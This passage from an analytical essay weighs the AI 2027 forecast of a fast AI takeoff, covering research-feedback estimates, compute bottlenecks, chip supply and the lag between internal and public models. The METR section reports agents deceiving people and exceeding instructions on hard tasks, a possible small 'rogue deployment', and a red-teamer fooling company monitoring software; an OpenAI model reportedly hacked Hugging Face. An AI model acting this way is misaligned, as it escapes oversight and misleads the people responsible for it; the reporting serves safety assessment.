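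Davidson doubles his estimate of *r* to allow for this, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is too little. The argument for measuring up is good, because a takeoff is supposed to produce new abilities and not just reproduce old ones with less compute. But it doesn't yield a number, because nobody can run the 2015 algorithms on enough chips to see how much compute they would need to match the new abilities. If no amount would be enough for some abilities, it is unclear what to put into the equation. Ho and Whitfill add that the correction could go the other way. Intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, and using it as the measure of output would lower *r*.

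Measuring only efficiency also has a weakness, because it treats enough poor researchers as equal to one excellent one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If quantity could always replace quality, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli therefore separates the two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much research a chip can do on the tasks that AI already performs, and capability is the share of research tasks that AI can perform. Each has its own version of *r*, and both must be above 1 for a software intelligence explosion. If only efficiency improves quickly, the tasks that still need people eventually limit progress. If only capability improves quickly, a fixed supply of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks.

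The efficiency value is the 1.07 in the table. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The resulting *r* is 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.6 to 8.2.

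This partly supports Kokotajlo and Lifland, because capability seems to have improved much faster than efficiency. But in Tadepalli's model the slower of the two decides the outcome, and in 80% of his simulations that is efficiency. Both values exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect only the spread of published evidence. The capability figure also depends on how closely 96 test tasks resemble the real work of an AI company. The model treats doing a task better as the same as doing it more efficiently, so it leaves out what Kokotajlo and Lifland care about most, an AI with better research judgement than any number of people could supply.

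The simulations are more useful for showing that the rate of efficiency progress is the most important thing to learn. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fastest fifth. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the result, while learning all the other inputs together would remove only 24%.

### How much progress fits into a year

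Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) combines *r* with two other quantities: how much faster research becomes when AI first takes it over, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. Davidson and Houlden draw all three at random from wide ranges and simulate what follows, holding the number of chips fixed.

They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone compresses more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it compresses more than ten. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, including the usual gains from extra computing power. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, Davidson's earlier estimate for three years was 50%, and three years of progress corresponds to a rise in effective compute of roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times.

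*AI 2027* estimates that getting from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence would take 114 human-only years, assuming a research staff that never grows. Those years would raise total research from 15 years' worth to 129, or 3.1 doublings. A company that kept doubling its research effort every ten months, as the leading ones recently have, would do that much research in about two and a half years if the extra researchers were as productive as the existing ones. That is close to the other forecast's three years, so the two forecasts differ less in how much research they expect than in what it would achieve. In *AI 2027*, those 3.1 doublings make AI research 80 times as fast, whereas at an *r* of 1.2 they would make AI about 13 times as productive.

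The limits of software also matter, because *r* should fall as AI approaches them. GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and the economy, by default caps software efficiency at 10,000 times today's level, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low. Davidson's earlier model, published in 2023, allowed a trillionfold improvement. It gave a 65% chance of an explosion from software alone, but the typical explosion raised effective compute only 100 to 1,000 times before it ended.

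### What the revised model changed

In December 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues replaced the original calculation with the *AI Futures Model*. The new model simulates the research process in three stages instead of estimating how many years people would need for each milestone, and it lets the company's computing power keep growing.

The first stage ends when AI has automated coding. The model estimates when this will happen by extrapolating METR's time horizon to a guessed threshold, adjusting for AI's help with research and for slower growth in staff and chips. The second stage ends when AI's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Its length depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly that taste improves. AI makes little difference at first, when it replaces only the researchers with the weakest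 taste, but has a larger effect as everyone starts to rely on its judgement. In the third stage, AI does all the research, and progress continues towards the limits of intelligence.

By the third stage, faster coding adds little because chips for experiments are scarce, so further acceleration has to come mainly from better taste. The group therefore asks whether better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, which it calls a taste-only singularity.

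Whether AI-driven research speeds itself up depends on how much each doubling of effective compute improves the AI's research taste and how much harder it makes further progress. In the median case, taste improves by about 19% and progress becomes about 24% harder. Each doubling therefore takes about 5% longer than the one before, so taste alone doesn't produce an explosion. Research speed doubles after about four of these doublings, so *b* is 1.2, which is equivalent to an *r* of about 0.8.

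The group is very unsure of these numbers. In 38% of its simulations the doublings do get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in *AI 2027*, with *b* below 0.7. The group attributes most of the change since the original forecast to a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. It based that estimate on how fast AI has moved from ordinary to top human performance on other measures. This is better evidence than a guess about human-only years, but it is indirect, since none of those measures tests research taste at an AI company.

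In this model too, takeoff can still be fast when *b* is above 1, because the company keeps adding chips and automated coding still helps a little. With Lifland's inputs, 38% of simulations get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence at least as fast as the original forecast's median. (The match with the share in which taste alone accelerates progress is a coincidence.) The longer stretch from the automated coder to superintelligence takes less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%.

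Lifland raised these to 30% and 60% for his overall view. He expected AI to also speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy, which the model leaves out, and he thought companies with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, found that such wider effects can make a large difference, but not necessarily within a year. In their simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth explosive within six years.

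METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), which presents Kwa's stripped-down version of the model, shows how much the result depends on taste. This version has 8 inputs instead of 33, doesn't model research taste separately, and lets the automated share of work approach but never reach 100%. Under these assumptions, a software explosion can't happen, and the percentage growth rate of software efficiency eventually falls. Software still becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035 in most simulations, partly because computing power keeps growing. Kwa meant the model to predict when AI automates research, not how fast takeoff is afterwards, and he notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster. Without superhuman taste, his simulations suggest enormous change over several years.

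Kokotajlo shared most of Lifland's views on takeoff but trusted the model less on takeoff than on when coding would be automated. In the model, early takeoffs tend to be fast. Among the simulations that reach the superhuman coder in 2027, 35% have a *b* below that of *AI 2027*, about twice the overall share. He suspected that later takeoffs could instead be faster, because they would begin with far more chips. He expected little evidence on takeoff speed to arrive during 2026, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more than the value of any one input.

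## Could better software be enough, or does computing power set the pace?

Automated researchers could speed up AI research enormously on a company's existing chips if progress depends mainly on good ideas, but they would spend most of their time waiting for experiments if it depends mainly on running them.

### The chips in the story and the chips in use

Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain computing power equal to about ten million H100s in 2027. They set aside 5% of it to run AI researchers and expect that share to support 200,000 copies, each producing about 400 tokens (word fragments) a second. Dean (2025), who co-wrote the scenario with them, estimates in *Compute Forecast* how the company would divide all of its computing power.

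| | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fleet, in H100-equivalents | 4 million | 7 million | 15 million |
| Training runs | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Chips for experiments | 0.24 million | 1 million | 5.3 million |

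In the story, experiment compute grows more than fivefold during 2027, partly because the company takes chips away from customers. But Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed when they calculate the speed of takeoff. Dean expects experiments to become an increasingly tight constraint. He keeps the AI researchers' share of compute at 6% because running more of them would leave fewer chips for their experiments.

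Even so, the AI researchers would be short of chips. The 200,000 copies do the work of 50,000 researchers at 30 times human speed, which is equivalent to 1.5 million people. If those 50,000 AI researchers outnumber the human ones 30 to 1, the company would have about 1,700 human researchers, with roughly 140 experiment chips each in 2026. By the third quarter of 2027, there would be about two chips for each human researcher's worth of AI labour.

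AI companies' chip fleets are growing about as fast as Dean projected. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) defines an H100-equivalent by peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, when Google DeepMind had about 1.58 million and Anthropic had 1.19 million. The midpoint of OpenAI's two figures is 1.06 million, close to Dean's projected 2025 average of 1 million.

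Outside forecasts of power capacity suggest that OpenAI's computing power will roughly quadruple again in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). That would bring it to about 7 million by the end of the year, which matches Dean's figure for early 2027. OpenAI internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, and Dean forecasts about 10. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, well above the $30 billion Dean expected the leading company to spend.

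Anthropic is buying on a similar scale, but much of its capacity will come later. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) reports that the company had contracted 15 gigawatts by October 2026. Between 5.9 and 9.6 gigawatts of this is tied to specific sites, which the project expects to be online in 2028. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) describes a securities filing that lists $895.4 billion in spending commitments, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

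The total fleet in the story is therefore plausible, but outsiders know little about how much of a real fleet goes to experiments. Dean assumes that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth as much compute on experiments as on training runs. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) relies on a press report that puts research compute at a third of training compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less than half of its R&D compute that year on final training runs and the rest on research and experiments. These categories may not match exactly, but if Epoch AI is right, companies already give experiments a large share of their compute and can gain much less by raising it than the company in Dean's story does.

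### Why research needs experiments

No theory reliably predicts whether a change to a model's design or training data will help, so researchers have to train models with and without the change and compare them. Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a typical company in which each team does one small training run a week, with tiny runs in between to find bugs. The best ideas go on to larger tests and eventually into the main model.

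Chips also limit research in other ways. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for experiments, inference compute to run AI researchers, and the compute and data for training. Better algorithms do not make AI much better at research until a company has trained a model with them. A shortage of any of these resources can weaken the feedback from better AI to faster research.

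Many models of takeoff leave out some of these limits. Tadepalli's simulations met the conditions for a software explosion 49% of the time, but he modelled only whether AI labour can replace human labour. He says the model does not cover cases where a shortage of compute for experiments or training prevents an explosion.

### A hundred times the labour on the same chips

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company raises its ratio of compute to labour by 2% when σ is 2, but by only 0.5% when σ is 0.5. Economists call the inputs substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

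Whitfill and Wu combine research compute *K* and labour *L* in a standard formula:

research effort = (γ × *K*^ρ + (1 − γ) × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here γ is the weight on compute. At a σ of exactly 1, the formula becomes *K*^γ × *L*^(1 − γ).

Suppose that labour and chips both start at 1 and have equal weight, and that AI then multiplies labour by 100 while the chips stay the same. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½, and research effort becomes (½ + ½ × √100)², or about 30, so research is about 30 times as fast. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1, and research effort becomes 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 100), or 1.98, so research is only about twice as fast.

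| σ | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 2,550 | none |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power (σ) is 0.5 and labour is already this abundant, adding more labour barely speeds up research, while doubling the number of chips nearly doubles its pace.

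If computing power and research labor are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion on fixed chips is that *r* is above 1. If the two are complements, an explosion happens only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their rule is about endless growth, but a one-year takeoff needs only a large finite increase. If σ is a little below 1, the ceiling on research speed can be very high. With equal weights and a σ of 0.9, the ceiling is 512 times the original speed, and 900 times as much labour makes research 16 times as fast. That is a smaller speedup than in *AI 2027*, but still a huge one.

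Kokotajlo and Lifland already assume that chips greatly limit research. Their superhuman AI researchers are 30 times as fast and 30 times as numerous as the human staff, which is 900 times as much labour, yet they speed up research only 25-fold. With equal weights and a σ of 1, the formula gives a 30-fold speedup. So Kokotajlo and Lifland agree with their critics that extra labour has sharply diminishing returns, but the two sides disagree about whether the speedup has a ceiling.

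The forecast's informal poll on compute cannot settle the value of σ. After adjusting the answers, Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work at 40% of normal speed. That figure is equally consistent with a σ of 1 and a compute weight of about 0.4, or a σ of 0.5 and a compute weight of one-sixth. If staff work 30 times as fast, the resulting speedups are similar, about 8 with a σ of 1 and 5 with a σ of 0.5. With 900 times as much labour, they are about 60 and 6.

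### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff during this period, and the companies bought much more of it. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that labour and compute are strong substitutes.

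They then tried a version in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the leading models, not just some quantity of compute. Those models grew so quickly that the price of each near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute itself got cheaper. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. In theory σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

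Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute at every company. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. The problem is quite severe because the second version also uses training compute as an explanatory variable, so the equation largely explains training compute with itself. The near-zero σ may be partly an artefact.

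The first estimate has a different weakness. If raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely. Both estimates also treat all labour as equal in quality. They are based on companies that were hiring more people, whereas a takeoff would involve hundreds of times as much labour, much of it better than any person's.

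### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Smaller experiments are the most obvious way around a shortage of chips. If researchers can learn what they need from a model a thousandth the size of the leading one, the same chips can run a thousand times as many useful experiments. Whitfill and Wu include this in their formula and point out that a constant advantage doesn't affect whether an intelligence explosion happens. But if AI researchers kept getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, the effect would be like continually buying more chips. Going from a thousandth of full size to a ten-thousandth would have the same effect as having ten times as many chips.

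How far this can go depends on whether algorithms that help small models also help large ones. Whitfill and Wu note that techniques suited to GPT-2 might be bad for GPT-4, a much larger model. By one estimate, better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues later tested important innovations on small models and added published estimates for others, but could account for less than a hundredfold gain. Most of the gain they could eventually explain came from replacing the LSTM, an older type of neural network, with the transformer, whose advantage grows with scale.

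This counts against a takeoff driven by software alone. Some apparent past software progress came from companies training ever larger models, which made the transformer more valuable. If training compute stopped growing, that source of progress would stop too. AI researchers limited to small tests might also overlook the ideas that matter most.

However, Gundlach's team found the transformer's growing advantage by training small models of several sizes and extrapolating the trend. Good researchers can apparently detect some scale-dependent improvements with little compute, as long as they look for a trend across sizes and not just a better score. Better research taste could therefore save a lot of compute, though some faults will probably appear only in a full-sized model.

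### Amdahl's law and the arguments from Epoch AI

Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that stay slow limit its overall speedup. The law is a special case of the same formula, with σ equal to 0.5 and γ equal to the share of time that research spends waiting for chips.

Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that better taste makes each experiment more valuable, which amounts to raising *K* without new hardware. Their case depends heavily on this, because they accept that hardware and delays would soon limit AI research without better experiment selection. They guess that an AI at the limits of intelligence could be at least 1,000 times better than today's researchers at choosing experiments. If anything close to that is possible, a very fast takeoff could happen with a fixed supply of chips, but it probably couldn't if the real figure is closer to five times.

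Erdil and Barnett estimated that *r* was near or below 1 once they allowed for experiments and data. They had good reason to distrust estimates based on labour alone. AI companies added chips and researchers at the same time, so crediting all past progress to the researchers exaggerates what extra labour can do. The same overlap makes it hard to show that the progress came from the chips. Historical data also cannot rule out gains from judgement better than any human's, since no company has ever had it. Erdil and Barnett's objection is therefore stronger against a takeoff that relies on the number of AI researchers than against one that relies on their better judgement.

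Epoch AI's GATE model, which links investment in chips to automation and economic growth, includes a separate limit on how much software can improve. By default, it caps gains in software efficiency at 10,000-fold. By Kokotajlo and Lifland's conversion, that would allow a takeoff roughly three years' worth of recent progress, or a little more, before it needed new chips. It would allow less if companies used up part of the gain before takeoff began. But the cap is an assumption, and raising it would remove this obstacle but would not change the need for experiments.

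### Data and the time it takes to retrain

AI models also need data to learn from. If companies run short, they can generate more with the models they already have, but that also takes chips. Dean expects the leading company to use between 22% and 27% of its compute to generate data in 2027. He guesses that in 2024 OpenAI generated about 16 tokens with GPT-4o for every one good enough to keep.

Generating data works best when a computer can check the results, as it can by running tests on code, so it would help less with research taste. The *AI Futures Model* treats progress on data as proportional to progress on algorithms. Lifland thinks modelling data separately would probably push back the forecast date of automated coding a little, at least if generated data turns out to be a poor substitute for real data.

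Retraining imposes a delay that extra researchers cannot remove. If they invent a better training method, the AI doing the research does not improve until a new model is trained. Dean estimates that training Agent-2 takes 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations. In late 2027, the company's entire fleet of chips could perform about 4 × 10²⁸ in a quarter, so repeating the run from scratch would take six weeks with every chip, or seven and a half months with the 20% of the fleet that Dean allots to training.

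Dean's company avoids this by continuing to train its 2026 model in 2027 instead of starting any large new ones. It adds about 10²⁸ operations between March and August and the same again by December. Better algorithms could also shorten the runs. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut the seven and a half months to about three weeks, but only for a model no better than the old one. A company in a takeoff would want to use much of that gain to make the next model more capable, which would lengthen the run again.

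Even a short minimum time per doubling can slow progress that is expected to accelerate. Suppose the first doubling of software capability takes three months and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before. Ten doublings then take just under ten months. If no doubling can take less than one month, they take 13.6 months, and with a two-month minimum they take 21. These figures assume a separate round of training for each doubling. A company that combined several doublings in one round would lose less time, but the AI systems doing its research would go longer between upgrades.

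The *AI Futures Model* has included the leading model's training run in its simulation since August 2026. Before that, the simulation applied every software improvement as soon as somebody found it. The change made takeoff somewhat slower overall and very fast takeoffs less likely. One member of the group that built the model also gives a 25% chance that other delays, which the simulation leaves out, would make the step from the automated coder to top-expert-dominating AI take at least six months, even if the simulation gets there sooner. That estimate is a guess, but it is reasonable to expect a real company to face more such delays than the simulation includes.

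### How many more chips could a company get within a year?

Better chip designs would help only slightly in such a short time, because new chips are slow to reach mass production. Dean expects AI to automate some chip design in 2027, mainly for chips specialised in running models. The average new AI chip would then be 2.4 times as efficient as an H100, compared with 2.2 times on the existing trend. This improvement of about 9% would apply only to new chips.

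Dean expects shortages of high-bandwidth memory and of advanced packaging, which connects memory to processors, to hold growth in chip production to about 65% a year. Data centres take even longer to build. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that a single campus will hold 5.1 million H100-equivalents, half of OpenBrain's average fleet, but not until the last quarter of 2028. A company whose takeoff began tomorrow would have to rely mostly on chips that it or another buyer had already ordered.

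An AI company could still get more compute for research by reassigning chips that serve its customers. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, so shutting every product would roughly double the R&D share but eliminate nearly all its revenue. A company could also rent compute from competitors, as Anthropic agreed to do in 2026. Its deal with xAI covers all of the Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. Such deals are quick but expensive. Nolan reports that Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 mainly on compute bought under short-term commitments.

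Together, these measures might multiply a company's experiment compute several times within a year, mostly by using existing chips differently. If labour and compute are strong complements, research would speed up by about the same factor, far less than the 250-fold and 2,000-fold speedups in the last months of the *AI 2027* scenario.

Automating hardware matters much more if takeoff lasts several years, because that leaves time to build factories and data centres. A later takeoff would also start with more chips, though the supply might be growing more slowly by then. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI's compute had been quadrupling every year while the world's total tripled. If those rates continued for both companies, they would be using about 80% of the world's total within five years. After that, they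 could grow only as fast as the whole industry, unless AI had already begun to speed up the economy that builds the chips.

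## How far ahead of public models are the ones inside the companies?

An AI company can use a model for research as soon as training has produced a usable version, which can be months before anyone outside the company sees it. The scenario therefore follows OpenBrain's internal models rather than its products.

### The lag in the story

In the *AI 2027* scenario, the lag between internal use and public release grows. OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1 in late 2025 and releases it in early 2026, after competitors' public models have matched its previous model. Agent-2 arrives in January 2027, and in May OpenBrain still has no near-term plan to release it. OpenBrain has Agent-3 internally from March, but in July it releases only Agent-3-mini. Competitors' public models also lag, and those released in July only approach what OpenBrain had in January.

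Only the immediate team, OpenBrain's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies know what Agent-2 can do. Britain's AI safety institute has an agreement to see OpenBrain's models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only public release as deployment, so the institute learns nothing about Agent-3.

### Dated cases from 2026

Measuring the lag requires knowing when a model was first used internally and when it was released, but companies usually announce only the release. Anthropic published both dates for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff could use an early version from 24 February, and the company announced a release to selected partners six weeks later, on 7 April.

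| Model | First known internal use | Release | Reason for delay or restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February 2026 | 7 April, to selected partners only | Hacking ability |
| Unnamed OpenAI research model | Unknown, but by August | None known | Unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | 3 September, to selected organisations, with wider access promised within days | Extra safety tests because of hacking ability |
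| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown, but by 28 September | Cancelled (expected in October) | Fell short of OpenAI's safety standards |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown, but by 28 October | 28 October, to selected cyber defenders; 10 November, to paying users | Early access for defenders |

Six weeks is only a rough measure of Anthropic's lead. The February version was early, so Anthropic probably spent part of that time finishing the model. But only partners who maintain important software got access after six weeks, and Anthropic let them use the model only for cybersecurity. It decided against general release, mainly because Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. Anthropic's safety policy did not require this decision.

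OpenAI's cases show how little outsiders may know about when a company first has a model internally. The public learned of one of its internal research models because the model had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Thurrott, *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*). OpenAI then slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026) and gave the model first to businesses so that they could fix vulnerabilities (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026).

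GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, in October, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*), so the lag between the internal model and its public release has no end date. The decision doesn't by itself stop OpenAI from using the model for research, although a model that is unsafe to sell may also be unsafe to use internally.

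Google's staff clearly had Gemini 4 Carbon before anyone outside did. By the time of the announcement, they had seen it run for days on long engineering tasks, and the Chrome team had compared its software patches with those of another company's model, according to Constantin (2026) in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*. Their lead could have been a few weeks or several months. Only the second part of the delay has known dates. Paying users got access on 10 November, 13 days after the first cyber defenders, according to Keverenge (2026) in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*.

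The one measured lag is much shorter than the four months between Agent-3 and Agent-3-mini, but one case is weak evidence of the typical lag. The known reasons for holding models back also differ from the story's, since they all concern safety rather than saving chips for research. But stated reasons can't settle the matter, because OpenBrain also cites danger when it keeps Agent-2 for research. Stronger evidence of a difference is that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave outside organisations access to powerful models, which OpenBrain does not do with Agent-2.

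Safety checks now briefly delay internal use too. Before giving staff wide access to Mythos Preview, Anthropic held its first 24-hour review to make sure a model would not damage the company's own systems. OpenAI introduced an evaluation that Astra and similar models must pass before internal use.

### More copies, running for longer

A company's second advantage is that it can run far more copies of a model than its customers can, even when they have the same one. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), said companies have "like 10,000x more compute" than outside users. This is a rough impression, not a measurement, but prices give an idea of what such a gap would mean.

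At the speed the story assumes, one of OpenBrain's 200,000 copies of Agent-3 produces about 35 million tokens a day. Google has charged $20 per million output tokens for Carbon since the introductory price ended on 1 December. At that price, a customer would pay about $690 a day for one copy's output and $138 million a day, or about $50 billion a year, for the output of all 200,000, before counting the text that the models read. A customer with a ten-thousandth of OpenBrain's copies would have 20 and pay nearly $14,000 a day. Wildeford's ratio therefore fits a fairly large business customer, and the gap for an ordinary subscriber would be much wider.

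This comparison is between the company and a single customer. Dean forecasts that in 2026, customers together will use seven times as much of the leading company's compute as its own AI researchers do. But those thousands of customers work on different problems and cannot build on one another's unpublished results, while the company can direct all its copies of the model at a few research questions.

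Extra copies help most when a computer can check the answers. If one attempt at a hard problem has a 1% chance of success, ten independent attempts have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. It would be smaller still for choosing a research direction, because nobody can quickly tell which of 300 proposals is the good one.

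Longer runs have a similar effect, because an agent that works on a problem for days can test an idea, find the fault and try again many times. Customers can also pay for long runs, but usage limits and cost make them stop sooner. An outside test that gives a model a few hours and a modest budget may therefore underestimate what the same model achieves inside the company.

### What outsiders have been allowed to test

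METR's first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026, is the broadest outside assessment of internal models so far. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how staff used the models. METR tested the models on six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, such as hacking METR's infrastructure and working out how to imitate sunlight.

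The internal agents were already doing substantial engineering work at the companies. Where progress was easy to check, as in rewriting existing software or finding vulnerabilities, they completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse on tasks that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent. This mix of strong engineering and weaker judgement is close to what would be expected before takeoff in the scenario, although METR was assessing danger, not research taste.

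METR mainly asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", in which they run without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a very small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. On hard tasks, the agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish or appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no flagrant attempts to gain long-term power.

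A METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the attempt almost immediately if it had also read the researcher's notes, as it can read the reasoning of an AI that reasons in writing.

METR thinks assessing a whole company at regular intervals is much more promising than the current practice of assessing each model at release. This matters a lot in a takeoff because by release day a model has already done weeks or months of research. But METR published its report in May, nearly two months after the period it covers. That delay is tolerable at the current pace of progress but would be a large part of a one-year takeoff.

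METR later examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which let it see benchmark scores for internal models, training compute data and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz notes that the public version of the assessment leaves out some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions, including its analysis of bottlenecks, so readers can't fully check it.

Governments have also begun to ask about internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes three regulatory frameworks that require leading developers to report on the risks of internal use. These rules address the loophole that keeps the British institute uninformed in the story. But the required reports describe safeguards and remaining risks rather than give dated measurements of what the newest models can do.

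### What the lag does to forecasts

A constant lag would be easy to handle. If every model came out six weeks after staff started using it, the public trend would run six weeks late but rise at the correct rate. A growing lag also makes the trend look too slow. If the lag increases by *g* months for each month of internal progress,

apparent rate of progress = true rate ÷ (1 + *g*)

If the lag grows by one month every two months (*g* = 0.5), public models seem to improve at two-thirds of the true rate. If the lag shrinks, they seem to improve faster than they really do. A company that delays one model and then releases the next one quickly can therefore appear to pause and then jump ahead, even if its internal progress was smooth.

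Mowshowitz argues that someone looking only at public models in the 2026 data could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but that adding the unreleased models shows an acceleration.

The same lag also hides more progress as research speeds up. By June 2027 in the story, overall progress is five times as fast as normal, so a six-week lag would hide about seven months of normal progress. In the story's nine-month takeoff, the public first sees something close to Agent-3 after four months, when the takeoff is almost half over. With a six-week lag, the public would first see evidence about 15% of the way through, though forecasters would need some of the remaining time to interpret it.

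Outsiders also find it hard to predict when a release will come, and they can overestimate the lag as well as underestimate it. Based on a reported training start on 21 July 2026, FutureSearch expected the flagship Gemini 4 model to become generally available around June 2027, with only a 10% chance before mid-March. But Carbon reached paying users in November 2026. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket did better. According to MindStudio, they gave a 68% chance of a Gemini 4 release by the end of October, and the first model in the family came out that month.

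### The pressure to release

Competition is the main reason to expect short lags. When Google announced Carbon, the model led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from many tests, with 59 points. Constantin reports that Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models had 58 and 57. With margins this small, a company that withholds its best model for a few months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. Google had released its previous model, Gemini 4 Argon, to paying users two weeks earlier, and it launched Carbon at an introductory price, half of the later one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the GPT-5.6 models became generally available.

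Companies also need revenue from their models to pay for research chips. *AI 2027* partly accounts for this pressure to release models. Competitors' releases prompt OpenBrain to release both Agent-1 and Agent-3-mini, and the authors expected a real company to release models more often than OpenBrain does. They assume that the pressure weakens during a takeoff, but no company has yet had to choose between serving customers and doing research while AI progresses as fast as it does in the story.

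A company can also satisfy customers without giving them its full capabilities. After Mythos Preview, Anthropic released its next model of this kind in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes only to trusted partners. Outsiders can still test Fable 5 on ordinary programming and much other research work, so this kind of restriction hides relatively little about a coming takeoff. Releasing only a smaller model, like Agent-3-mini, would hide much more, because its scores would understate the internal model's ability at AI research.

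## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

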